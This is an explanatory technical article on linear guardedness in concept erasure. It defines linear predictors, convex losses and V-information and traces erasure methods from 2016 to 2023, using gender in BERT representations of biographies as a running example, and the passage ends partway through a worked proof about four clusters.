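# Linear guardedness: what it means for a representation to hide a concept from linear classifiers

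## Background: representations, linear predictors and the constant predictor

Linear guardedness is a property of the numbers that a machine-learning model computes for its inputs. The numbers are linearly guarded against an attribute, such as the gender of the person a text describes, when no linear formula applied to them predicts the attribute better than a fixed guess that ignores them. "Better" means a lower average penalty, and the condition must hold for every convex penalty. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) formally defined the idea in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, using a quantity called V-information. Belrose and colleagues (2023) extended the definition to all convex penalties in *LEACE* and proved that it is equivalent to the numbers having the same average for every value of the attribute.

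Fairness is the most familiar reason to hide an attribute. Companies now use language models to screen job applicants, and Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that adding realistic details to the prompt, such as the company's name or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, could produce race and gender differences of up to 12% in interview rates. This happened even though the prompts warned the models against bias. When they adjusted the models' internal numbers along the directions that tracked race and gender, the differences fell below 2.5% in every case. Privacy is another reason. Hospitals can share the numbers that a model computes from a chest X-ray instead of the X-ray itself, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what else a recipient could learn from them.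 In its medical example, a hospital releases the numbers for detecting a collapsed lung, and a recipient might use them to infer whether the patient has a chest tube.

Researchers also hide concepts to find out what a model uses. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from one layer at a time of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and measured how well it then predicted missing words. Removal had little effect at the earlier layers and worsened the predictions most at layer 11. If the removal was incomplete, though, a small effect could mean either that the model does not use the information or that enough of it remained available. The hospital has a similar problem, because it learns little about other attacks from one that fails. Both the researchers and the hospital therefore need an exact criterion for when a concept is hidden,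 and from whom.

### A biography as a vector

One example can illustrate most of the definitions. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English-language biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the text after the opening sentence. In their invented example, the biography of Nancy Lee, a registered nurse, continues "She graduated from Lehigh University" and then mentions her experience in weight loss surgery and patient support. They took each person's gender from the pronouns, and they note that a two-valued gender label is a simplification that leaves some people out.

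De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted explicit signs of gender from the biographies, including first names and words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs". The classifiers still recognized some occupations more reliably for one gender than for the other. These gaps were smaller than before, but they still correlated with the existing gender imbalance in each occupation. The rest of a biography evidently carries gender too, and nobody can list every word that does.

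The alternative is to work on the numbers instead of the words. BERT turns a biography into a list of several hundred numbers, called the *representation* and written X. BERT produces such a list for every piece of the text, and Belrose and colleagues used the one from the last layer at a special marker that stands for the whole text. A single number in the list, called a *coordinate*, need not mean anything on its own.

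The *concept*, written Z, is the attribute to hide. Here it is gender, and each biography has a gender label. Labels are usually *one-hot* vectors, with one position per class, a 1 for the true class and 0 everywhere else. With the classes in the order woman, man, Nancy Lee's label is (1, 0). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses cat, chicken and dog, which become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Numbering the animals 1, 2 and 3 instead would put the chicken halfway between the cat and the dog. For two classes, a single 0-or-1 label is enough, and some of the arithmetic below uses it.

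### Scores, decisions and probes

A *linear predictor* is a function b + Wx, where x is the representation, W is a matrix with one row of weights per class, and b holds one number per class. The score for a class is the sum of the representation's coordinates, each multiplied by the matching weight in that class's row, plus that class's entry of b. The strict mathematical term for a function with the added b is "affine", but researchers who work on concept erasure mostly call it linear.

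Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that Nancy Lee's representation had only two coordinates, (2, −1). Let the row for "woman" be (0.5, 1) with an extra 0.2, and the row for "man" be (0.25, 0) with nothing extra. The scores come to

- woman: 0.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) + 0.2 = 0.2
- man: 0.25 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 0.5

The *softmax* function converts these scores, which in general can be negative or larger than 1, into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. Here that gives about 43% for woman and 57% for man.

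Choosing a class from the scores is a separate step. With several classes, the usual rule picks the class with the highest score, and softmax does not affect the choice because it keeps the scores in the same order. With two classes, we can subtract one score from the other and compare the difference with a cutoff, which Ravfogel and colleagues set to zero. A linear predictor with a cutoff is a *thresholded classifier*. In the example, this classifier incorrectly outputs "man".

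The cutoff discards information, since a difference of 0.01 and a difference of 50 lead to the same decision. Hardt and Recht (2021) observe in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that infinitely many functions produce any given yes-or-no rule. For example, x and x³ always give the same decision with a cutoff at zero. The cutoff also breaks linearity, because b + Wx changes smoothly with x while the decision jumps. A statement about scores therefore does not automatically apply to decisions, even when both come from the same W and b.

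A *probe* is a classifier trained on a model's representations to predict a property, without changing the model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method fairly critically. Whether a probe's score of, say, 87.8 is high depends on the comparison, and researchers have compared probes with the most common label, randomized versions of the model and human performance, among other things. The type of probe also matters, because a flexible, nonlinear one may memorize its training examples. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who retrained probes on random labels and found that nonlinear probes tended to do nearly as well on those as on the real ones. Even when a probe succeeds without memorizing, the model may not use the property, because the probe and the model are trained separately.

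When the goal is to hide a concept, we look for probes that fail, but a failure is harder to interpret than a success. The probe may have been too simple or poorly trained. Guardedness avoids this problem by requiring that no predictor in a chosen family, such as all functions b + Wx, succeed. The definition must therefore also specify what counts as success.

### Loss

A *loss function* assigns a penalty to each pair of prediction and true label. Hardt and Recht call its average over the population the *risk*, while other authors call it the expected loss. The simplest choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate.

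*Cross-entropy* uses the predicted probabilities instead. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the true class. In the example above, Nancy Lee is a woman and the predictor gave that a probability of 43%, so the loss is about 0.85. If the biography had described a man, the loss would have been about 0.55. The loss is 0 if the predictor is certain of the right answer and infinite if it is certain of the wrong one. The unit is the *nat* because the logarithm is natural, and *Dive into Deep Learning* converts one nat to about 1.44 bits.

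Cross-entropy is a *convex* loss, unlike the 0–1 loss. A loss is convex in the scores if the loss at the average of any two scores is never more than the average of their losses. For a woman's biography, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^−s), where s is the "woman" score minus the "man" score. If two such biographies have s = 2 and s = −2, their losses are 0.13 and 2.13, which average 1.13. If both had the average score, 0, each loss would be 0.69. Under a convex loss, spreading out the scores of examples with the same label while keeping their average fixed can never lower the average loss.

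The 0–1 loss, however, can increase when scores are averaged. If s is 1 for one of the women and −3 for the other, one decision is right and one is wrong, so the average loss is 0.5. If both get the average score of −1, both decisions are wrong and the average loss rises to 1.

In practice, convex losses are popular because the 0–1 loss can lead to instability. Curtis and Scheinberg (2017) note this problem in *Optimization Methods for Supervised Machine Learning* and say that a continuous loss can be used instead. Cross-entropy, whose two-class form they call the logistic loss, is one of the most common choices for linear predictors. They also list the squared error and the *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − ys), where y is +1 or −1 according to the true class and s is the score.

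### The constant predictor on a 70/30 split

A *constant predictor* gives the same output for every input, so it uses nothing from the biography. But that output can be chosen based on how common each label is, which often makes the predictor fairly accurate. If 70% of the biographies describe men and 30% describe women, answering "man" every time is right 70% of the time.

For cross-entropy the constant predictor has to choose a probability q for "man", and its average loss is

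−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), so q = 0.7. The best constant prediction is therefore the true proportion, and its loss is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 ≈ 0.611 nats. Other choices give a higher loss, such as 0.693 for q = 0.5 and 0.765 for an overconfident q = 0.9. The minimum, 0.611, is the *entropy* of the label split, which is the average surprise for someone who knows only the proportions. Belrose and colleagues note that this predictor's scores are the logarithms of the class proportions. Softmax turns those scores back into 70% and 30%.

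Each loss has its own best constant output and its own value there. For the 70/30 split:

| Loss | Best constant output | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | "man" | 0.30 |
| Cross-entropy | 70% man, 30% woman | 0.611 |
| Squared error, with woman = 1 and man = 0 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Hinge, with man = +1 and woman = −1 | +1 | 0.60 |

A constant predictor is a linear predictor with every weight in W equal to zero. The best linear predictor therefore does at least as well as the best constant one on the population it is meant for, and guardedness means that it does no better. If the biographies are linearly guarded, no choice of W and b gets the cross-entropy below 0.611, the squared error below 0.21 or the hinge loss below 0.60, and no linear predictor beats the best constant one on any other convex loss. Guardedness does not guarantee this for the 0–1 loss in the first row of the table, because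 that loss is not convex.

These numbers depend only on the class split. If half the biographies described women, the constant predictor would get 50% accuracy and a cross-entropy of about 0.693. A probe with 65% accuracy would then be using information from the biographies. On a 70/30 split, the same accuracy would be below the constant predictor's 70%.

### Averages, covariance and independence

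The remaining terms describe how a representation and a concept vary together. The *mean* of X, written E[X], is its average over all inputs, taken coordinate by coordinate. A *conditional mean* is the average over the inputs that meet some condition. When the condition is a value of the concept, the conditional mean is called a *class mean*. For example, E[X | Z = woman] is the average representation of the women's biographies. The overall mean is the average of the class means, weighted by group size. If a coordinate averages 1 among men and 2 among women, its overall mean on the 70/30 split is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3.

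The *covariance* of two quantities A and B is E[AB] − E[A]E[B]. It is positive when high values of A tend to come with high values of B, negative when high values of one tend to come with low values of the other, and zero when there is no linear trend. Quantities with zero covariance are *uncorrelated*. A representation has many coordinates and a one-hot label has several positions. The *cross-covariance* matrix lists the covariance of each coordinate with each position.

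*Independence* asks for much more. X and Z are independent when X has the same distribution in every group, which means the same spread, the same clusters and the same rare values as well as the same average. Knowing X then says nothing at all about Z. Independent quantities (with finite variance) are always uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can be strongly dependent. For an example, let Z be 1 for women and 0 for men, and suppose a representation has a single coordinate:

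In this example, 30% of people are women, and the concept Z is 1 for women and 0 for men. The representation X is 0 for every man and either −1 or +1, with equal chance, for every woman. The covariance is Cov(X, Z) = E[XZ] − E[X]E[Z] = 0 − 0 × 0.3 = 0, even though X² = Z.

The best-fitting straight line for predicting Z from X is flat, at a height of 0.3, which is also the best constant prediction under squared error. A linear predictor does no better than a constant one under the other convex losses either, so this representation is linearly guarded. However, squaring X reveals everyone's gender. He and colleagues point out that, in general, linear guardedness does not imply independence, and nonlinear predictors may still recover the concept.

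In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) aim for independence, but they build on a test that still uses covariance. They apply nonlinear functions to the representation and the concept, looking for a pair of functions whose outputs have nonzero covariance. If a rich enough collection of functions contains no such pair, the representation and the concept are independent. The example fails this test because squaring X and leaving Z unchanged gives Cov(X², Z) = 0.21.

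## 2016 to 2022: from testing with classifiers to a formal definition

Before 2022, researchers mostly tested whether they had erased a concept by training a classifier to predict it from the changed representations. They took low accuracy as a sign that the concept was gone. The criterion for erasure varied by method, and several of these tests turned out to be misleading.

### Removing a direction chosen by hand

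The earliest work dealt with word embeddings, which represent each word by one fixed vector. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) describes how, in 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues took differences between gendered pairs of words, such as "he" minus "she", computed the main directions among these differences, and set the components of neutral words along those directions to zero. Gender was therefore "removed" from a neutral word when the word had no component left along a direction that a person had chosen as the gender direction.

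This condition is easy to check but guarantees little. Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that such methods mostly cover up the gender information. Ravfogel and colleagues then measured how much of it a linear classifier could still find, using the 7,500 most male-biased and the 7,500 most female-biased words from GloVe, a public set of word vectors. They defined a word's bias as its component along "he" minus "she". After they removed ten hand-picked directions, including that one, a linear classifier still told the two groups apart with 80.7% accuracy. This was possible because other directions correlated closely with the one that had defined the labels. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test in which removing between one and ten of the main directions computed by the 2016 method had no significant effect on gender prediction.

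### Training against an adversary

Another approach builds the test into the model's training. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) studied this approach on tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. A small neural network, the encoder, turned each tweet into a vector. One classifier used the vector for a harmless task, such as predicting whether the tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji. A second classifier, the *adversary*, used the same vector to predict the author's race, gender or age group. Training adjusted the adversary to lower its loss and the encoder to raise that same loss.

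The labels were balanced, so guessing would be right half the time. In the emoji task, the adversary's accuracy on race fell to about 50% and stayed there, which looks like success. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the *attacker*, on its vectors. After 50 passes through the data the adversary was at 49.0%, while the attacker reached 56.0% with the same architecture and the same data. The same thing happened in their other settings, where "mention" is the task of predicting whether a tweet addressed another user:

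| Task and hidden attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For gender, adversarial training lowered the attacker's accuracy by less than two points. The encoder did not fully hide the attributes even in the tweets it was trained on. Attackers trained on most of those tweets and tested on the rest reached between 58.1% and 64.3%. Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger adversaries, a heavier weight on the adversary's loss, and several adversaries at once, but no variant removed the attribute completely. Five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy on the emoji task to 54.8%, but with ten, the emoji classifier itself no longer learned anything.

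During adversarial training, an attribute counts as removed when the current adversary fails to predict it. The encoder can cause this failure by moving the information to features that the adversary's current weights do not use. Elazar and Goldberg therefore set a stricter standard, under which an attribute has *leaked* if we can train a classifier to predict it better than chance, and is *guarded* if we cannot. The gap between the adversary's accuracy and a new classifier's can be far larger than in their experiments. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained BERT against an adversary on the occupation biographies, the adversary ended up close to random guessing at gender. New linear classifiers then predicted gender correctly 99.2% of the time, about as often as on a BERT from which no one had tried to remove gender.

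### Iterative nullspace projection

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues went back to removing directions, but they took the directions from trained classifiers. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, starts by training a linear classifier for the concept. With two classes, the classifier has a single weight vector w, which we can scale to length 1. The method then subtracts from every representation its component along w:

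Px = x − (w·x)w

If w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the score w·x is 2. The projected vector is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), and its score is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The projection moves every input into the *nullspace* of w, the set of vectors whose score is zero, so this classifier can no longer tell inputs apart. A classifier with other weights may still work, so the method trains a new one on the projected data, removes its direction too, and repeats until a newly trained classifier does no better than guessing from the label proportions.

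Ravfogel and colleagues defined what it means for a concept to be removed. They call a set of vectors guarded with respect to a class of classifiers if no classifier in the class predicts the concept better than guessing the majority label. If the class contains all linear classifiers, the vectors are *linearly guarded*. This is close to the modern criterion, but it uses accuracy instead of a convex loss. The stopping rule, however, checks only one trained classifier per round. In their experiments, they fixed the number of rounds beforehand, at 35 for the word vectors and 300 for BERT's representations of the biographies, and they acknowledge in an appendix that the choice was somewhat arbitrary in at least one case.

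After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy on the gendered words had dropped from 100% to 49.3%. A neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, which is consistent with the definition because the definition covers only linear classifiers.

### Making the groups inseparable

In *Obstructing Classification via Projection* (2021), Haghighatkhah, Meulemans and colleagues treated erasure as a geometry problem. In their main model, a property is easy to classify if a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) strictly separates the points with the property from those without it, and difficult otherwise. Such a boundary exists exactly when the two groups' *convex hulls* do not touch. A group's convex hull is the smallest convex region containing it, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins.

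Haghighatkhah and colleagues wanted to make one property difficult to classify linearly while keeping others easy. They proved that, for k yes-or-no properties that all start out easy and data with at least k coordinates, a single projection can do this if all 2ᵏ combinations of labels occur and no points line up by accident. For example, the guarantee covers hiding gender while keeping nurses distinguishable from others only if the data include male nurses, female nurses, and men and women in other jobs. If even one combination is missing, then in some datasets every projection that keeps the other properties easy also keeps the first one easy.

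Inseparability is a very weak standard for calling a concept "removed". Suppose 100 women all have the value 1 on a single coordinate, 99 men have the value −1, and one man has the value 2. The men's hull runs from −1 to 2 and contains the women, so gender counts as "difficult" to classify, yet a cutoff at zero classifies 199 of the 200 people correctly. An appendix to the paper gives a finer measure, based on the hinge loss plus a penalty for large weights. The goal is to find the projection that maximizes the lowest value any linear classifier can reach on this measure. When there is only one property to hide and nothing else to preserve, this objective has a single local maximum, so a simple uphill search finds the best projection.

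### The minimax game of 2022

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* has the same structure and applies it to a range of losses. Ravfogel and colleagues set up a game between a linear predictor with weights θ and a projection P that removes k dimensions:

min over θ, max over P, of the sum of loss(zₙ, θ·Pxₙ) over all examples n

Here xₙ is the representation of example n and zₙ is its label. The predictor receives only the projected vector Pxₙ. Training adjusts the predictor's weights to lower the loss and adjusts the projection P to raise it. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) restates this game and focuses on k = 1, where the projection removes a single direction.

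With squared error, the game has an exact solution. For centered data, the direction to remove is the covariance between the representation and the label. Once it is removed, the best linear predictor's average loss equals the variance of the label, which is also the loss of the best constant predictor. On the 70/30 split from the background section, that loss is 0.21.

This solution also explains why iterative nullspace projection can need many rounds. A classifier's weights depend on how the coordinates vary with each other as well as on how they vary with the concept, so they often point in a different direction from the covariance. Suppose the label z is +1 or −1 with equal chance, n is independent noise that is also +1 or −1, and the representation is (z + n, n). The best predictor subtracts the second coordinate from the first and recovers z exactly, so its weights are proportional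 to (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves a quantity proportional to the sum of the coordinates, z + 2n. This sum is 3 or −1 when z = 1 and 1 or −3 when z = −1, so a cutoff at 2 still gets 75% right. A second round would remove everything, including the noise. The covariance with z is 1 for the first coordinate and 0 for the second, so removing the covariance direction removes only the first coordinate. That leaves n, which carries no information about z.

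For cross-entropy, Ravfogel and colleagues found no such formula, so they searched for a projection by gradient steps. The search is hard because an average of two projections is usually not a projection. They therefore allowed such averages during the search and converted the result into a true projection at the end. The game did not converge smoothly in their experiments. To decide when to stop, they repeatedly froze the projection, trained a linear predictor against it until its loss stopped improving, and tested that predictor on separate data. They considered the concept removed when this newly trained predictor was no more accurate than the majority guess. Ordinary adversarial training lacks this check.

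On BERT's representations of the biographies, removing one direction lowered the accuracy of gender prediction from 99.3% to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% achieved by always guessing the majority class. Iterative nullspace projection lowered it only to 99.0% after one direction and had to remove about 100 to reach a similar level. Removing that many reduced the accuracy of occupation prediction from 79.1% to 71.9%, whereas removing the single direction left it at 78.9%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) likewise reports that one well-chosen projection guards word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection. These results suggest that the many rounds needed in 2020, which had been a sign that gender occupies dozens or hundreds of directions, reflect the procedure more than the way gender is represented.

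### What a failed classifier leaves open

These experiments support the background section's warning about failed probes. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary and attacker had the same architecture, so one network's failure to detect a concept is weak evidence that even another network of the same kind will fail.

The choice of classifier family can also mislead. After iterative nullspace projection, a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel (a standard method for drawing curved boundaries) did no better than chance on the word vectors, while the neural network reached 85.0% on the same vectors. Anyone who had used only the support vector machine as a nonlinear test might have concluded that gender was gone. When Ravfogel and colleagues tested both kinds of classifier after the minimax method, both exceeded 90%.

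Poor training is less of a worry with linear predictors. Once the projection is fixed, cross-entropy is convex in the weights, so training cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum. But the tests above reported accuracy, and accuracy can stay the same while the predicted probabilities improve. Suppose a representation has one coordinate X that is either 0 or 1, and 100 biographies are distributed as follows:

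| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| X = 0 | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Men are the majority in both rows, so no classifier beats the 70% accuracy of always answering "man", and the biographies are guarded under the 2020 definition. But a biography describes a woman 45% of the time when X = 1 and only 20% of the time when X = 0, so X still helps estimate the probability that a biography describes a woman.

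### V-entropy and V-information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced a measure that covers a whole family of predictors and reflects such differences. Their motivating example is an intercepted coded message. In Shannon's information theory, the message contains a great deal of information about the sender's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode it. But it is useless to someone who cannot break the code. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to what a given set of predictors can do.

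They call this set the *predictive family*, V. Each member f takes either a representation x or no input, written ∅, and returns a probability for every label. The family must also satisfy *optional ignorance*, which means that if a member of V ever returns certain probabilities, V also contains a member that returns those same probabilities for every input and for ∅. Log-linear models, which turn a linear predictor's scores into probabilities with softmax, meet this condition because we can set all the weights to zero and choose b to give those probabilities.

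The *V-entropy* of the concept is the lowest average cross-entropy that the family can reach without seeing the representation:

H_V(Z) = inf over f in V of E[−ln f[∅](Z)]

The *conditional V-entropy* is the lowest it can reach with the representation:

H_V(Z | X) = inf over f in V of E[−ln f[X](Z)]

In both formulas f[·](Z) is the probability that f gives to the true label. "Inf" (infimum) is the lowest value that the loss attains or approaches, which matters because a log-linear model may need ever larger weights to get closer to a loss of zero. *V-information* is the difference between the two entropies:

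I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

For log-linear models, H_V(Z) is simply the entropy of the label split. In the table above it is 0.6109 nats, the loss of the best constant predictor. With X, the best log-linear model predicts "woman" with probability 20% when X = 0 and 45% when X = 1. To do so it uses b = ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.386 and a weight of about 1.186 on X. The average loss is 0.5004 among the 60 biographies with X = 0 and 0.6881 among the other 40, so

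H_V(Z | X) = 0.6 × 0.5004 + 0.4 × 0.6881 ≈ 0.5755

and the V-information is 0.6109 − 0.5755 = 0.0354 nats. The coordinate is slightly informative about gender, although it never changes the best guess.

V-information is never negative, because of optional ignorance, and it is zero when X and Z are independent. Processing the data can never increase Shannon's measure, but it can increase V-information, as when decoding the intercepted message makes it more useful to an ordinary reader. This difference matters when a second classifier works on the output of a first one. For a numerical target and linear predictors with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, V-information equals the R² of linear regression multiplied by the variance of the target.

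Whether a representation hides information depends on the choice of V. On three datasets common in fairness research, Xu and colleagues trained features to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks, then tried to recover the attribute with other families. The features usually hid the attribute best from the family used in training.

### Why mutual information was too strict

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information becomes Shannon's *mutual information*, I(X; Z), which is zero only when X and Z are independent. In their paper on log-linear guardedness, Ravfogel and colleagues considered requiring I(X; Z) = 0 but rejected it because a criterion for linear predictors needs a weaker condition.

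Mutual information and V-information differ in the background section's example, where X is 0 for every man and either −1 or +1 for each woman. The mutual information is 0.611 nats, the entire entropy of the label. The V-information for log-linear models is zero, because any weight on X spreads out the women's scores without changing their average, which cannot lower a convex loss.

No linear predictor can use this representation to predict the concept, but the representation would still fail a test for mutual information. A linear eraser could pass this stricter test only by deleting the coordinate, because shifting or rescaling it would leave the three values distinguishable. Deleting the coordinate would also remove any other useful information it held. Xu and colleagues point out that mutual information is also hard to estimate when a representation has many coordinates.

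### Guardedness with a tolerance

With these pieces in place, Ravfogel and colleagues could define guardedness in one line. An eraser h *ε-guards* the representation X with respect to the concept Z, over the family V, if

I_V(h(X) → Z) < ε

The tolerance ε is the largest reduction in cross-entropy that we are willing to ignore. Left unchanged, the table's coordinate is guarded at ε = 0.05 but not at ε = 0.01. Nothing is guarded at ε = 0, because V-information cannot be negative and the inequality is strict. The exact condition, that no predictor in V beats the best constant one, corresponds to being guarded at every positive ε. Guardedness is called log-linear when V is the set of log-linear models. The paper also gives a version based on accuracy.

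This definition applies to the population, the true distribution from which the biographies come. In practice we have only a sample, so Ravfogel and colleagues add an *empirical* form, which keeps the inequality but averages over the N examples in a dataset instead of over the population. A dataset is log-linearly guarded if, up to the tolerance, no log-linear model fits its labels better than one that always predicts the label proportions.

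Empirical and population V-information can differ greatly. If ten biographies are each represented by several hundred coordinates of random noise, a linear predictor can almost always separate them perfectly by label. The empirical V-information then equals the entire label entropy, although the population value is zero. The opposite error can occur when an eraser fitted to a sample removes every linear trace of the concept from that sample but leaves some in new data.

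Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the difference. If the logarithms of all predicted probabilities lie between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the empirical and population values differ by no more than

4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

where R, the *Rademacher complexity*, measures how well the family can fit random noise in a sample of size N. Take B = 5, which means that no label ever gets a probability below about 0.7%, and δ = 0.01. Even with the 255,710 training biographies used in 2020, the second term alone is about 0.06 nats. That is more than the 0.0354 nats in the table, so the bound could not show that such a small leak was real or that it was absent. It also assumes a representation fixed in advance, whereas an eraser is normally fitted to data. Ravfogel and colleagues left precise guarantees for empirical guardedness to future research.

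A trained predictor's average loss over the population is never below H_V(Z | X), so subtracting that loss from the label entropy gives a lower bound on the V-information. If a predictor has a loss of 0.5755 on the 70/30 split, at least 0.0354 nats are available. If it only matches the constant predictor's loss of 0.6109, the V-information could still be above zero, because a better predictor might exist. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues proved a class-mean condition that made it possible to check linear guardedness without training a classifier.

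## 2022 to 2023: what a classifier trained on guarded data can reveal

People usually train another classifier on a guarded representation, for example to predict occupations from biographies after removing gender, and then use that classifier's decisions. Several papers had assumed that these decisions could not reveal gender as long as the new classifier was linear. Ravfogel and colleagues published *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* in July 2023 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Toronto. The paper uses two theorems and a set of experiments to show that this assumption is true in a narrow case but false in general.

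### The assumption

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues split a neural network into an encoder, which turns a text into a vector, and a final linear layer, which turns the vector into one score per occupation. They kept the encoder fixed, removed gender from its vectors by iterative nullspace projection, and retrained only the final layer. Because this layer is trained only on guarded vectors, they argued, it "cannot take Z into account when making its predictions", where Z is gender in this case. They warned that this would not guarantee other kinds of fairness, such as classifying men and women in the same occupation correctly at equal rates.

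Research on how models work relied on the same reasoning. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed linguistic properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often its word-prediction layer still chose the right word. Removing coarse part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Removing information about where phrases begin made almost no difference (94.0% before, 94.2% after), so they concluded that BERT does not use phrase boundaries at this stage.

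That conclusion holds only if the removal prevents the word-prediction layer from using phrase boundaries. The layer computes linear scores, but BERT then chooses one word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. If that choice can still depend on phrase boundaries, unchanged accuracy does not show that BERT can do without them.

Elazar and colleagues cautioned that they had removed only linearly present information. When they removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on the later layers came within about 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. But the layers in between are nonlinear, so we can't tell from this result whether a linear final layer could also recover part of speech.

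### Why the data-processing inequality does not help

For mutual information, there would be nothing to investigate. The *data-processing inequality* states that

I(t(X); Z) ≤ I(X; Z)

for any function t. If a representation has no mutual information with gender, then nothing we compute from it has any, and that includes an occupation classifier's decisions.

The proof is short if we think of mutual information as V-information for a family that contains every predictor. Suppose f predicts gender from the output t(x). Applying t and then f predicts gender from x with the same loss, and this combined predictor is also in the family. So the best predictor from x does at least as well as the best predictor from t(x).

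A smaller family may not contain f(t(x)). In the background section's example, squaring the representation reveals everyone's gender and raises the V-information for log-linear models from zero to 0.611 nats. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that such a step creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. Xu and colleagues consider it a strength of their measure that processing can raise V-information, because the purpose of learning features is to make labels easier to predict. This is a problem for anyone trying to hide a concept, because later processing can make the concept easier to predict too.

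Whether the inequality holds depends on what the occupation classifier outputs. If it outputs its scores, b + Wx, then a log-linear model of the scores is also a log-linear model of the representation x, so such a model can get nothing from the scores that it could not get from x. If the classifier outputs only its decision, which jumps at the boundary between two occupations, the proof no longer applies, even though the decision is a function of the scores and so cannot contain more Shannon information than they do.

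### A guarantee for two output classes

A gap in a proof is not yet a leak, and with only two output classes Ravfogel and colleagues were able to close the gap. From here on, let X be the representation after erasure. The new classifier chooses between two occupations:

Ŷ = 1 if θ·x + φ > 0, and Ŷ = 0 otherwise

Here θ holds the weights and φ is a constant. Someone then tries to predict gender, which also has two values, from Ŷ alone.

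An ordinary log-linear model of Ŷ can give one probability of "woman" when Ŷ = 0 and any other when Ŷ = 1. As a function of x, that is a step, and in general no log-linear model of x reproduces it. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore proved their result for a *discretized* family, written V^δ. Each member computes a log-linear model's probability of "woman" and replaces it with one of two fixed values:

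- δ, if the probability is at least ½
- 1 − δ, if it is lower

With δ = 0.75, for example, every biography gets a probability of 75% or 25%, however far it lies from the boundary. Theorem 3.2 in the paper states that, for this family,

if I_V^δ(X → Z) < ε, then I_V^δ(Ŷ → Z) < ε.

To prove it, take any member q of the family that predicts gender from Ŷ. Since Ŷ is either 0 or 1, q is fully described by two numbers, each equal to δ or 1 − δ. For each of the four combinations we can find a member r that makes the same predictions directly from x:

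| q's probability when Ŷ = 1 | q's probability when Ŷ = 0 | A matching r |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 1 − δ | weights θ, constant φ |
| 1 − δ | δ | weights −θ, constant −φ |
| δ | δ | weights 0, a positive constant |
| 1 − δ | 1 − δ | weights 0, a negative constant |

The match is exact if no biography lies precisely on the boundary, which the proof assumes. Every loss that the family can reach from Ŷ is therefore also within its reach from X, so H_V^δ(Z | X) ≤ H_V^δ(Z | Ŷ). Subtracting both sides from H_V^δ(Z) gives

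I_V^δ(Ŷ → Z) ≤ I_V^δ(X → Z) < ε

which completes the proof. In effect, the data-processing inequality holds again, because applying a cutoff and then a discretized model never leads out of the discretized family.

The argument fails when there are three or more output classes. The classes then divide the space into several regions, and a predictor that takes Ŷ as input can output "woman" for any combination of them, including two regions on opposite sides of the space, which no single flat boundary can separate from the rest.

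### Four clusters that reveal everything

Ravfogel and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a drawing of four clusters in a plane. In an exact version, a quarter of the biographies lie at each of four points. Women are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

These representations are linearly guarded. Take any linear predictor of gender, with score s(x) = b + w·x, and compare it with its mirror image, s′(x) = b − w·x. The mirror image gives (1, 1) the score that the original gave (−1, −1), and the other way round. Both points belong to women, so the women's average loss does not change. The same swap happens between the two men's points. The two predictors therefore have the same average loss. Their average is

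½(b + w·x) + ½(b − w·x) = b

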